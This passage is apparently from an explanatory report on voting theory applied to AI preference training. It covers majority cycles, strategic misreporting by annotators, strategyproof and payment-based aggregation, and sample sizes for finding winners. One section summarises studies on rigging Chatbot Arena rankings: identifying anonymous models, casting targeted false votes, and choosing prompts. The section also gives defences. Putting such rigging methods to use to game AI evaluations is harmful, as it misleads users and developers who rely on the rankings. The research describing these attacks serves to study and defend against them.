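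They prove that, with at least three annotators, the chance of a cycle somewhere among n responses is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that don't depend on n. The chance approaches one so quickly because the responses can be divided into separate groups of three, and in this model the order within each group is independent of the order within the others. With three annotators and equal weights, each group has a 1 in 18 chance of containing a cycle. Three hundred responses make 100 groups, so the chance that none of them contains a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3 percent.

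The chance of a Condorcet winner falls more slowly. For m annotators, it is proportional to

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉),

up to logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. Sauermann had already found this rate for impartial culture with an odd number of annotators, and Liu and colleagues extended it to unequal weights. With three annotators the exponent is −1/2, so 100 times as many responses make a winner about 10 times less likely. With five annotators the exponent is −2/3, and a winner becomes about 22 times less likely.

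An example with three annotators and 10,000 responses shows where the exponent comes from. One response beats another if at least two annotators rank it higher. An unbeaten response typically has to be in about the top 1 percent of all three rankings, because if two annotators each rank 100 rivals above it, about one rival will be above it in both rankings. With equal weights, a given response has a one in a million chance of being that high in all three. There are 10,000 responses, so the chance that any of them is unbeaten is roughly 1 in 100, which is n^(−1/2).

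### Does the result apply to real annotators?

The theorem's most important assumption is the number of annotators. Under the Luce model, an annotator prefers X to Y with probability w(X)/(w(X) + w(Y)), where w is the weight. In a large population, the majority therefore always prefers the response with the larger weight. Cycles are then impossible unless weights are equal, so those in the theorem result from asking too few people.

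For example, if A, B and C have weights of 9, 6 and 4, then 60 percent of the population prefer A to B, 60 percent prefer B to C, and 69 percent prefer A to C. The majority preferences of three annotators form a cycle 4.2 percent of the time, not much less than under impartial culture. With 101 annotators, the chance is below 0.1 percent. Liu and colleagues keep the number of annotators fixed while the number of responses grows, and leave open what happens when both grow.

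Bounded weights matter because they limit how much better one response can be than the others. Suppose the best response has nine times the weight of each rival, so 90 percent of people prefer it to any given rival. A majority of a three-person panel will still prefer that rival 2.8 percent of the time. Against 100 rivals, the best response loses to almost three on average. If its advantage could keep growing with the number of responses, it could stay unbeaten. Real collections of responses include many that nearly everyone thinks are bad, and adding more of those adds little risk that a good one will lose.

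Annotators' rankings are also probably not independent, because annotators share reasons for their judgments, such as disliking factual errors, and fall into groups with similar views. Liu and colleagues show that a winner still becomes unlikely if a minority of annotators can have any rankings, but their result requires the rest to follow the model.

They acknowledge that in practice annotators usually rank only a few responses. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to expect a Condorcet winner when a handful of annotators judge thousands of similar responses, but a much weaker one when a thousand people judge six distinct behaviours.

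### A cycle somewhere or a cycle at the top

With three options and no ties, a cycle means there is no Condorcet winner. With four or more, there can be a Condorcet winner even if other options form a cycle. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three responses form a cycle, while a fourth beats each of them, with 53, 52 and 51 percent of the vote. No reward model can represent all of these majorities, but every Condorcet-consistent rule chooses the fourth response.

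A cycle therefore matters for choosing one option only if it is at the top, inside the Smith set. Lower cycles matter to developers who need a full ranking, or who train a reward model on all the comparisons and rely on its scores for all the options.

### Why shared values make cycles rare

The loan responses can be ordered from most to least directive as A (a recommendation), B (considerations on each side) and C (questions only). Voters have single-peaked preferences if each has a favourite point in such an order and likes options less the further they are from that point in either direction. Someone who likes A best must then prefer B to C, and nobody can put B last. Both groups in the loan example fit this pattern.

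Duncan Black showed in 1948 that single-peaked preferences guarantee a Condorcet winner when the number of voters is odd. If the voters are lined up by their favourites, the winner is the middle voter's favourite. The middle voter and everyone to their left prefer it to any option further right, and together they are a majority. The same argument applies to options on the left. If the winner is removed, preferences over the remaining options are still single-peaked, so there are no cycles among those options either.

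A few exceptions can't produce a strong cycle. For C to beat A and A to beat B, some voters must rank C-A-B, which puts B, the middle option, last. If only 5 percent do, the two majorities can't add up to more than 105 percent, so the smaller is at most 52.5 percent. The opposite cycle needs voters who rank A-C-B, and the same limit applies.

Voters only have to agree on what the line is, not on which end is better. That is harder when responses differ in several ways at once. Suppose three annotators each want a different combination of length and caution, and they judge a response by how close it is to their ideal. Unless the three ideals lie on a straight line, you can always change a response slightly to bring it closer to two of them, so every response loses to some other response. This requires a continuous range of responses. With only a few options, cycles are rare even in several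 dimensions. In one set of simulations with 201 voters, five candidates and either two or four dimensions, at most 2 percent of elections lacked a Condorcet winner.

### What happens in elections

Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, counted Condorcet winners in four large collections of ranked ballots.

| Source | Contests | No Condorcet winner | Average number of voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 2 (0.4%) | 70,794 |
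| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 14 (1.3%) | 5,125 |
| Australia | 328 | 0 | 48,475 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 5,884 (26%) | 33, in polls with a winner |

The online figure includes ties, which are common in small groups, so it doesn't measure how often cycles occur. Andrew Myers, who runs the polling service, counted cycles in an earlier set of 10,354 polls. He found them in 17 percent of polls with at least 10 votes, but in only 2.1 percent of those with at least 100 and 1.2 percent of those with at least 300. An older summary of 37 studies found cycles in 9.4 percent of 265 elections, but researchers are more likely to write about an election that has one.

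The few cycles in public elections tend to include a very narrow majority. In a 2021 Minneapolis council race with about 10,000 voters, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight of Worlobah's supporters had put Arab above her, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. In a 2022 school board race in Oakland, the narrowest majority in the cycle was 46 votes.

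Even without a Condorcet winner, the choice of rule may not matter. Todd and Volić report that minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze agreed in all 16 public elections that lacked one, apart from complications with ties in two. They name Worlobah as the Minneapolis winner under all three rules, but by the margins they print, all three should elect Arab, whose only defeat is the narrowest.

Elections usually have few candidates, many voters and familiar political divisions. Developers are in a similar position when they use a large panel to choose from a short list of distinct policies, but not when they choose among hundreds of sampled responses.

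### False cycles in small samples

Separate comparisons produce more false cycles than full rankings. If an odd number of voters rank three options at random, the chance of a cycle is at most 8.8 percent. If different people judge each pair and every majority is a coin toss, two of the eight possible results are cycles, so the chance is 25 percent. The chance is higher because no one has to be consistent across all three pairs.

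Suppose 52 percent of a population prefers A to B, 52 percent prefers B to C, and 52 percent prefers A to C, and a separate sample of 101 people judges each pair. Each sample's majority has about a 66 percent chance of matching the population's, and the three sample majorities form a cycle 23 percent of the time. If the population really had a cycle of 52 percent majorities, the samples would show one 32 percent of the time. A cycle in the data is therefore very weak evidence of a cycle in the population. With 1,001 people per pair, the chance of a false cycle falls to about 9 percent.

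### What comparisons of AI systems show

There are few measurements for AI, and two from 2026 compare whole models rather than responses to the same prompt. Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, found a Condorcet winner in every dataset of language-model comparisons they examined, but cycles among lower-ranked models were common. In Chatbot Arena (later LMArena) votes on tasks involving images, Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp beat every other model, while Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. We can't tell from the observed majorities alone whether this cycle is real or a product of sampling.

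Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, used 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of models to test whether sampling noise could explain departures from a Bradley–Terry model. If such a model is correct, the log odds of the pairwise shares add up to zero around any loop of models. Xing found that 4.2 percent of the variation in the log odds broke this pattern. Simulated votes from a fitted Bradley–Terry model gave 2.5 percent on average and reached 4.2 percent less than 1 percent of the time. No single loop of three models stood out, and the evidence weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side.

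This is evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, but it doesn't count majority cycles. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with 60 percent of the vote, the majorities rank A first, B second and C third. But the model would predict 69 percent for A over C, so the log odds for A over B, B over C and C over A don't add up to zero.

Results for whole models also can't show how often responses to one prompt form a cycle. Opposite cycles on two prompts can cancel out in the average. Conversely, three models can form a cycle overall even if every prompt has a clear winner, because the models' ranking can differ across prompts, as the options' ranking does across the three voters in Condorcet's paradox.

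Some datasets contain cycles by design. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built them from ratings of responses for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, using a different quality for each comparison so that the preferences formed a cycle. The resulting sets of 216 to 363 examples can test whether a model can learn cycles, but they don't measure how often people's preferences form them.

To measure this directly, researchers could have the same few hundred people compare every pair in a small set of responses, and repeat this for many prompts. Six responses make 15 pairs, so 300 people would make 4,500 judgments per prompt. Because each person would judge every pair, researchers could also tell whether a cycle came from stable disagreement between groups or from individuals who contradicted themselves.

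## How far can voters steer the result by misreporting?

Every table so far shows results for honest voters, but a voter can sometimes get a result they prefer by giving a false answer. Suppose the 40 voters in the three-response table really rank the loan responses B-A-C. They prefer a balanced answer to a firm recommendation, and a firm recommendation to a response that only asks questions. The table below shows the Borda totals when these voters answer honestly and when they don't.

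| Ballots | A | B | C | Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 voters are honest | 160 | 140 | 0 | A |
| The 40 put A last | 120 | 140 | 40 | B |
| The 60 also put B last | 120 | 80 | 100 | A |

Theorists call this tactic burying. Only 21 of the 40 voters need to use it to put B ahead, because each false ballot lowers A's score by one point. Every Condorcet-consistent rule still chooses A, which beats both rivals 60–40 even with the false ballots counted.

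The 60 can still make A win by burying B in return, but mutual burying can also elect a response that every voter thinks is the worst. Suppose 34 voters favour A, 33 favour B and 33 favour C, and all 100 think D is the worst. If they all rank D second to hold back their favourite's two rivals, D wins with 200 points, because no other response can get more than 168.

The same lie works with single comparisons. B's supporters choose C when developers ask them to compare A with C. They have no reason to lie about pairs that include B, so their answers all fit the ranking B-C-A, and checking each person's answers for contradictions would not expose the lie.

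### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out

A rule is strategyproof if no voter ever gains by misreporting. Suppose voters may hold any ranking of the options, and a rule takes their complete rankings, always names one winner, and can choose any of at least three options. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, which always picks the favourite of one particular voter.

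Under any rule that chooses an option when a majority ranks it first, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting, even with only three voters. This includes every Condorcet-consistent rule. Suppose the voters' true rankings are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, so every option is some voter's last choice. If the rule chooses A, the second voter can report C-B-A instead. Two of the three voters now rank C first, so C wins, and the second voter prefers C to A. If the rule chooses B or C, the voter who ranks that option last can gain in the same way by swapping their top two options.

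The theorem doesn't apply in several cases. With two options, majority rule is strategyproof, since a false vote can only help the option the voter likes less. Rules that draw the winner by lot need a separate theorem. Some rules are strategyproof when voters' preferences are known to follow a pattern, and payments can change what a voter stands to gain. Where the theorem does apply, it proves only that a profitable lie exists for some set of ballots, not how often one exists, how much the voter would gain, or whether the voter could find it.

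### Creating a false cycle

Condorcet-consistent rules resisted the lie about the loan responses, but they don't always. Consider three responses to another request.

| Voters | True ranking | Reported ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | A-B-C | A-B-C |
| 10 | C-A-B | C-A-B |
| 49 | B-A-C | B-C-A |

On the true rankings, A is the Condorcet winner, beating B 51–49 and C 90–10. The 49 voters who already rank B above A can't change the result between those two by misreporting. They can only make A lose to C, by falsely ranking C above A, and this works because ten other voters sincerely prefer C to A. On the reported rankings, A beats B by 2 votes, B beats C by 80, and C beats A by 18.

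A's win over B is now the smallest in a cycle, so minimax, Kemeny, ranked pairs, Schulze and Split Cycle all switch to B. Copeland's rule gives a three-way tie. This misreporting takes more coordination than burying under Borda's rule. At least 42 of the 49 must take part, because C's margin over A has to exceed 2 points.

The other voters can respond. If the ten who rank C-A-B move A to the top, A beats C 51–49 and wins again. If the 41 instead retaliate by reporting A-C-B, C beats B 51–49 and A 59–41. C is then the Condorcet winner on the reported ballots, even though 90 of the 100 voters think it is the worst response.

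The maximal lottery limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. It chooses A for certain on the true rankings, but on the false ones it chooses A 80 percent of the time, B 18 percent and C 2 percent. The lie therefore gives the 49 an 18 percent chance of their favourite, B, and a 2 percent chance of their last choice, C. If their satisfaction is 1 with B and 0 with C, the lie raises their expected satisfaction whenever their satisfaction with A is below 0.9.

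### Strategyproof rules that use chance

In 1977 Gibbard extended the theorem to lotteries. A random rule is strategyproof if misreporting can never raise a voter's expected satisfaction, whatever strengths of preference lie behind the voter's ranking. He proved that every such rule is equivalent to picking at random among simpler rules, each of which either depends on only one voter's ranking or can choose only between two fixed options. Random dictatorship belongs to this family, but maximal lotteries do not.

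Another strategyproof rule suits pairwise data particularly well. It draws two options and one voter at random, then chooses whichever option that voter prefers. The voter's answer only decides between those two options, so the voter gains nothing by lying. An option's chance of winning is proportional to its Borda score, because it wins whenever it is drawn and the voter prefers it to the other option.

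With honest ballots on the loan responses, this rule chooses A with probability 160/300, or 53 percent, and B with probability 140/300, or 47 percent. If B's 40 supporters bury A, the chances become 40 percent for A, 47 percent for B and 13 percent for C. This moves 13 percentage points from their second choice to their last without helping B. Burying A therefore leaves them worse off, although it helped them under Borda's rule, which uses the same scores.

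The drawback is that the result depends heavily on chance. On the four-response table, B wins 26 percent of the time, A 26, C 25 and D 23, although D loses to every other response. With ten options, one that everybody ranks first would win only 20 percent of the time, because four in five of the possible pairs don't include it. Letting all the voters decide the chosen pair by majority is also strategyproof and would never choose D, but it has the same 20 percent limit.

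Random dictatorship draws one voter at random and chooses that voter's favourite; voters may have unequal chances of being drawn. Gibbard showed that, with at least three options, it is the only kind of strategyproof rule that never chooses an option when everyone prefers another. But it needs first choices, which scattered comparisons don't supply.

### How often does lying pay?

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick showed in 1989 that under several familiar rules, including Borda, Copeland and minimax, a voter who knows all the other ballots can build a successful lie one position at a time, if there is one. For some other rules, including ranked pairs, finding such a lie is NP-hard. This difficulty protects against misreporting only in the worst case and with many options, because with six options a computer can try all 720 possible ballots. Elchanan Mossel and Miklós Rácz later proved that profitable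 lies can't become extremely rare when voters rank at random, unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or to a choice between two options.

Simulations measure more directly how often voters can change the result by misreporting. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2016) and Durand (2023), who used real ballots, studied groups of voters who misreport in coordination. Both studies found instant-runoff voting among the more resistant rules. In these simulations, the manipulators know all the other ballots, which real voters seldom do.

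Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, asked what one voter can achieve with less. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to vote dishonestly in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received one voter's satisfaction with every candidate and one kind of information about the electorate:

- how many voters put each candidate first, or only the order of those counts
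- all the margins, only their order of size, or only the majority graph
- the candidates who would win if everyone were honest

The network then chose a ballot for the voter. The researchers measured its average gain over an honest ballot, as a fraction of the gap between the voter's best and worst candidates. They compared this with the gain of an ideal manipulator who knew every other ballot.

They tested eight rules on three kinds of artificial electorate. In one, each voter's satisfaction with each candidate was random. In another, voters' rankings clustered around a shared ranking. In the last, voters and candidates were points on a plane, and voters preferred closer candidates.

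Borda was among the easiest rules to exploit. Small networks learned to do it, and the majority graph alone was enough information, though knowing the margins increased the gain. Black's rule, which chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise, shared some of this weakness.

Minimax and Split Cycle were the hardest to exploit overall. When voters and candidates were points on a plane, even the best networks could not gain by misreporting under either rule. In the other two electorates, large enough networks gained under all eight rules, but they gained much more under some rules than others.

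The rules compared differently when manipulators had limited information. An ideal manipulator gained more under instant-runoff voting than under several other rules, but the networks had difficulty finding beneficial misreports. Given only the winner under honest voting, they achieved 30 to 40 percent of the ideal gain under instant-runoff voting, but gained almost nothing or lost under minimax and Split Cycle.

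The experiment also weakens the case for relying on computational hardness to prevent manipulation. Nanson's rule, which repeatedly eliminates candidates with below-average Borda scores, is NP-hard to manipulate when the number of candidates can grow, yet networks learned to manipulate it in two of the three electorates. Manipulation did become harder to learn with more candidates. The ideal manipulator's gain rose between three and six candidates, but the networks achieved a smaller share of it.

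Small details of a rule can matter as much as its general approach. Stable Voting, which refines Split Cycle by breaking its ties, was barely open to manipulation with 11 voters but noticeably more open with 10. With an even number of voters, margins can be exactly zero, which gives a single ballot more influence.

All these results concern one voter misreporting while the others answer honestly. The researchers did not test groups of voters misreporting together, or elections in which everyone misreports. As they point out, one voter can almost never change the result when thousands take part, so their findings apply most directly to small panels.

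### What strategyproof training would cost

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) apply the theory to AI training in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In their model, a response has numerical features, and each annotator gives every feature a positive or negative weight. An annotator's satisfaction is the sum of each feature's value times its weight. The developers estimate these weights from each annotator's judgments of many pairs, and they want the policy with the highest average satisfaction.

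Suppose one annotator cares only about detail and another only about warmth. Response A scores 0.5 on both features, while B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth.

| What the first annotator reports | Total for A | Total for B | Chosen | First annotator's true satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes detail, indifferent to warmth | 1 | 0.75 | A | 0.5 |
| Likes detail, dislikes warmth equally | 0.5 | 0.75 | B | 0.75 |

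This exploits an existing method that maximises total satisfaction. A similar lie defeats one that tries to help the worst-off annotator.

A single liar can do far more harm than this. In another of their examples, one annotator pretends to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody. The lie gains the annotator almost nothing but costs the others nearly all their satisfaction. This is a worst case rather than a likely one, and it depends on the other annotators having preferences so weak that one extreme report outweighs all of them together.

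Preventing annotators from ever gaining by misreporting can also greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues use Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem to prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k annotators achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare. Suppose ten annotators each have a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and all ten share a second choice worth almost 1 to everyone. The shared choice gives a total of nearly 10, but a dictatorship, fixed or random, always picks somebody's favourite and gets about 1. A rule restricted to two options does no better when the shared choice isn't one of them.

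### The median as a remedy

The way around this result is to restrict the preferences voters can have. In the false-cycle example, the true rankings are single-peaked when the responses are ordered B, A, C. The favourites are B for 49 voters, A for 41 and C for 10, so the middle voter's favourite is A. Choosing the middle favourite is strategyproof when preferences are single-peaked, as Hervé Moulin discussed in 1980. B's supporters are already at one end of the order, so naming a different favourite can only move the result away from them. Their successful lie was to rank A, the middle option, last, which they cannot do when voters report only their favourites. However, developers have to know the order before they collect the votes.

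Kleine Buening and colleagues use the same idea for each feature separately. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate each annotator's weights from that person's own comparisons.
2. Find the range of weights that would also fit those comparisons reasonably well.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across annotators. Do this for every combination of weights within the ranges.
4. Choose the policy that does best when judged by the least favourable of these medians.

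For example, suppose five annotators give warmth weights of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. The average is 0.6 and the median is 1, so both favour more warmth. If the first annotator reports −300 instead, the average falls to −59 and the policy becomes cold, but the median is still 1. The first annotator could change the median only by reporting a weight above 1, which would raise it and favour even more warmth.

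The guarantee assumes that developers can adjust each feature without affecting the others. The two-response example violates this assumption, because B gains detail only by losing warmth. Real responses involve similar trade-offs. For example, an answer can't both recommend lending the money and leave the decision entirely to the user.

Even under that assumption, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because an error in the estimated weights can turn a small positive median into a negative one. The bound on what an annotator can gain by misreporting shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per annotator, so halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons. The bound on lost welfare has a term proportional to k/√n, where k is the number of annotators. If k doubles, each annotator must make four times as many comparisons to keep that term the same,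 which means eight times as many in total.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also claim that the policy approaches the best one as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow. Their proof relies on the median weight approaching the average, which holds for symmetric distributions but not in general. If 60 percent of annotators give warmth a weight of 1 and 40 percent give it −2, the median is 1 but the average is −0.2. The method would add warmth even though average satisfaction would be higher without it, and recruiting more annotators would not correct this.

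The method was not tested on real annotators. It also needs many comparisons from each person and a record of who made each one, so it would not work on data where each annotator judges only a few pairs.

### Paying for honesty

Another approach charges annotators for the influence of their answers. Suppose A is worth $3 more than B to Ana and $2 more to Ben, while B is worth $4 more than A to Cem. A wins by $5 to $4. Each person then pays whatever their report cost the other two:

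- Without Ana, B would have won. Ben and Cem would have been $2 better off between them, so Ana pays $2.
- Without Ben, B would also have won. Ana and Cem would have been $1 better off between them, so Ben pays $1.
- Cem did not change the result and pays nothing.

If Cem exaggerates and reports $6, B wins, but he pays $5 for a result worth $4 to him. Reporting his true value of $4 is his best strategy, whatever the others report.

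Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, apply ideas from auctions like this one to AI feedback. Their annotators divide 100 percent among several answers to show how much they like each, instead of picking a winner from each pair. Park and colleagues assume that each annotator wants the combined opinion to be close to their own and wants to pay as little as possible. They design the charges so that honest reports are best for each annotator and the combined opinion maximises total welfare.

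Kleine Buening and colleagues object that payments are often impractical. Developers normally pay annotators, so they would have to subtract the charges from a fee, and annotators would need to put a price on how an assistant behaves. Charges of the kind in the example also fail when voters coordinate their reports. If Ana and Ben both report $100, A would still win if either one were left out, so neither pays anything. They could defeat Cem this way even if B were worth $90 to him.

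### False votes on public comparison sites

People other than annotators may have the strongest reasons to lie. On Chatbot Arena (later LMArena and now Arena), anyone can vote without seeing the models' names, and companies use the resulting ranking in their marketing. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed that simple software could tell with more than 95 percent accuracy whether a particular model had written an answer, which would let an organised group consistently support one model despite the anonymity.

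The researchers estimated the effect by adding false votes to a copy of the site's records. Most one-place moves among the top five models took fewer than 1,000 false votes. Moving the fifth model to first took 3,127, while moving the lowest-ranked model up four places took 381 because that model had fewer genuine votes. Since the site rarely offers the model a group wants to promote, the group would have to start far more comparisons than the number of false votes it needs, about 206,000 to move the fifth model to first.

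Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that false votes raise a chosen model much more when they are also cast in comparisons between other models. Chatbot Arena fits one set of Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes. If model X has often beaten Y, a false vote for Y over Z makes Y look stronger, and X's earlier wins then count for more. Across 20,000 simulated votes, supporting only the chosen model raised it by about four places on average, and casting false votes in every comparison raised it by about ten. The chosen model still rose five or six places when it never appeared in a comparison.

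Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) show in *Leaderboard Hacking* that, besides manipulating votes, a provider can choose prompts that suit its model or enter irrelevant models that improve its rank, much as extra clones can change a Borda winner. They report that any evaluation using the Bradley–Terry model is vulnerable to manipulation if outsiders can choose the prompts, votes or models.

A few votes can change a ranking even when nobody cheats. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that removing two particular votes out of 57,477 changed the top model on Chatbot Arena. On MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully written questions and expert judges, it took removing 92 votes out of 3,355. Careless voting can also affect rankings. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) describes a case study in which replacing 10 percent of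 votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

The available defences make false votes more expensive without stopping them completely:

- **Limits on accounts.** Requiring a login and capping the votes from each account forces a group to obtain more accounts. Some honest users may vote differently, or leave, once they are no longer anonymous.
- **Checks on each vote.** Bot tests and limits on repeated prompts raise the cost of every false vote.
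- **Detection of unusual voters.** In the simulations by Min and colleagues, suspending users who gave the same answer many times in a row removed about 80 percent of the gain from a crude attack. Detection works much less well against people who imitate ordinary voting.
- **Removal of surprising votes.** Min and colleagues also discarded votes for a model when its opponent had at least a 70 percent predicted chance of winning. This cut the gain from about ten places to six or seven.

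The last defence also discards honest votes. If one model wins 70 percent of its honest comparisons with another, the filter throws out the remaining 30 percent, which makes the existing ranking harder to correct.

Openness creates a similar conflict. According to its *Leaderboard Policy*, LMArena publishes its ranking code and part of its data so that outsiders can check the results. The same information helps a dishonest group work out which votes would have the most effect. In January 2025, the site's operators said they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking, so the figures above show only what false votes could do.

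### Do annotators know enough to manipulate?

Recruited annotators usually have much less information than the networks in the experiments. They see two responses at a time and may never learn which other responses are in the data, how other people voted or how developers will combine the answers. A false answer about A and C can help B's supporters only if B is also an option, and an annotator who has never seen B has no reason to lie. Most annotators also have little stake in the result and make too few judgments to change it alone. In ordinary paid annotation, carelessness is probably a bigger problem than strategic misreporting.

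Burying takes very little knowledge, though. An annotator who dislikes firm recommendations can vote against every one of them, even when the alternative is worse. Nobody needs to calculate totals, and a group can follow the same instruction without further coordination. Each such vote lowers the score of firm recommendations in standard Bradley–Terry training, as it would under Borda's rule. Creating a false cycle is harder. B's supporters needed 42 people to join in, and had to know that A's lead over B was narrow and that another ten voters sincerely preferred C to A.

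Misreporting is a greater danger when developers ask the public to choose among a few announced policies. Everyone then knows the options, campaigners can tell supporters how to vote, and a published running total shows which rival to bury, that is, to vote against even when they prefer it to the other option. Keeping the totals private until voting closes removes some of that information and has little downside, but a campaign can often guess the leading rival from public debate.

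## How many comparisons does it take to find the winner?

Even when every voter is honest, developers see only a sample of the judgments the population would give. The sample's majority can differ from the population's, and the risk depends on how close the contest is.

### One pair

Suppose 55 percent of a population prefers X to Y, and developers ask n people drawn at random. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, limits the chance that the observed share misses the true one by ε or more:

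chance of a miss ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

With a 55–45 majority, the wrong option can come out ahead only if the sample is off by at least 5 points, so ε = 0.05. Limiting the chance of such an error to 5 percent gives n = ln(2/0.05)/(2 × 0.05²), or about 740 judgments. For a 51–49 majority, ε is 0.01 and n is about 18,400, because a gap one-fifth the size takes 25 times as many judgments. The judgments must also be independent, so asking 74 people ten times each is not a substitute for asking 740 people once.

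Four options make six pairs. The chance of getting the wrong majority in at least one pair is at most the sum of the six separate chances, so limiting each to 0.05/6 keeps the overall chance of error to at most 0.05. If every majority is at least 55–45, this takes ln(2 × 6/0.05)/(2 × 0.05²), or about 1,100 judgments per pair and 6,600 in total. The sum rule holds even if the same people judge several pairs, so 1,100 people could each judge all six.

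These figures are higher than necessary. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every possible share, and this version counts errors in both directions although only one could reverse the majority. Adding up the six chances of error also counts cases where several pairs go wrong together more than once. Calculating with the actual shares gives about 270 judgments for a 55–45 majority, 6,800 for a 51–49 majority and 3,400 for the six pairs.

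But these numbers all hold only if developers know how large the majority is. If they don't, they need the whole margin of error to lie above 50 percent. With 740 judgments, that margin is 5 points either way, so a true 55–45 majority passes this test only about half the time. For it to pass 95 percent of the time, developers need up to 2,950 judgments.

### Choosing the next pair

Developers can save many comparisons by using early results to choose which pairs to compare next. Suppose there are eight responses, one of them is the Condorcet winner, and no majority is closer than 55–45. A knockout tournament takes seven contests and leaves one response, which has beaten three others. Comparing it with the four it hasn't met brings the total to 11 contests and about 13,400 judgments, compared with 39,300 for all 28 pairs. Developers can skip the other contests among the losers because whether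 a response is the Condorcet winner depends only on its own results. If the last response instead loses one of its four extra contests, there is no Condorcet winner, because every response has lost at least once.

Algorithms for the dueling bandits problem repeatedly choose two options to compare and can change the pair after every judgment. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) distinguishes two ways to evaluate them. One counts comparisons, which suits developers who pay annotators for each answer. The other, called regret, adds up how much worse the displayed options were than the best one, which suits a search engine that tests rankings on real users.

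A representative algorithm is Relative Upper Confidence Bound (RUCB), which Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*. In round t it works as follows:

1. For each pair, take X's observed share against Y and add a bonus of √(α ln t / n), where n is the number of times the pair has met and α is a constant above ½. This is X's optimistic share.
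2. Pick a champion at random from the options whose optimistic share is at least 50 percent against every rival.
3. Pick as challenger the option with the highest optimistic share against the champion, and compare the two.

In the three-response table, A beats B and C by 60–40 and B beats C by 100–0. After 100 comparisons of each pair that match these shares, the bonus with α = 0.51 is 17 points. C's optimistic share against B is 17 percent, so C can't be champion. A still can, and so can B, because its optimistic share against A is 57 percent. The challenger is B or C if A is champion, and A if B is champion. Either way, the next comparison includes A, and the algorithm stops comparing B with C.

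RUCB's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds if there is a Condorcet winner. Without one, as in the four-response table, every response eventually drops out of the champion pool and the algorithm picks champions at random. Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2015) warn in *Copeland Dueling Bandits* that such methods may never reach a decision, and report that data from search engines regularly lack a Condorcet winner.

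### What each target costs

The number of comparisons needed also depends on what counts as the winner. In the table, K is the number of options, T is the number of comparisons made, δ is the permitted chance of error, and Δ is how far a pairwise share is from one-half.

| Target | Always exists? | Known bound |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | No | Comparisons: log(1/δ) × the sum of 1/Δ² over its K − 1 contests, or fewer |
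| Copeland winner | Yes | Regret: K² + K log T, or K log K log T |
| Borda winner | Yes | Comparisons: proportional to K if the lead in average share is large |
| Von Neumann winner (maximal lottery) | Yes | Regret: √(KT), up to logarithmic factors |

The bounds leave out constants, and regret bounds are not directly comparable with counts of comparisons.

*The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) shows that comparing losing options with each other can help identify a Condorcet winner that has a close rival. Suppose X beats Y by only 50.5–49.5, but Z beats Y by 80–20 and X beats Z by 80–20. Determining directly whether X beats Y takes about 74,000 judgments. If developers already know that a Condorcet winner exists, they can rule out Y with 25 judgments of Y against Z and rule out Z with another 25 of X against Z, which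 leaves X as the winner.

The saving depends entirely on that knowledge. If Y beat X by 50.5–49.5, the three options would form a cycle, and the same 50 judgments would not reveal it. Developers also have to find an option that clearly beats Y, which takes a long search if only one in a hundred does. Saad and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this search in general, and that theirs is close to the best possible.

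**Copeland winner.** Developers can identify a winner under Copeland's rule without settling every contest. In the four-response table, A, B and C each have two wins and a loss. To show that B is one of the winners, developers need only establish that A beats B, B beats C, C beats A and B beats D. Every response then has at least one loss, so none can do better than B's two wins and one loss. These majorities are all at least 60–40, and settling all four takes about 730 judgments. To find out whether A is also a winner, developers must settle its 51–49 contest with D, which alone takes 18,400 judgments.

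Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues propose two algorithms. The first can leave close contests between losing options unsettled, but its bound includes a K² term, where K is the number of options, that dominates when there are hundreds of them. The second avoids that term but may waste comparisons on those close contests.

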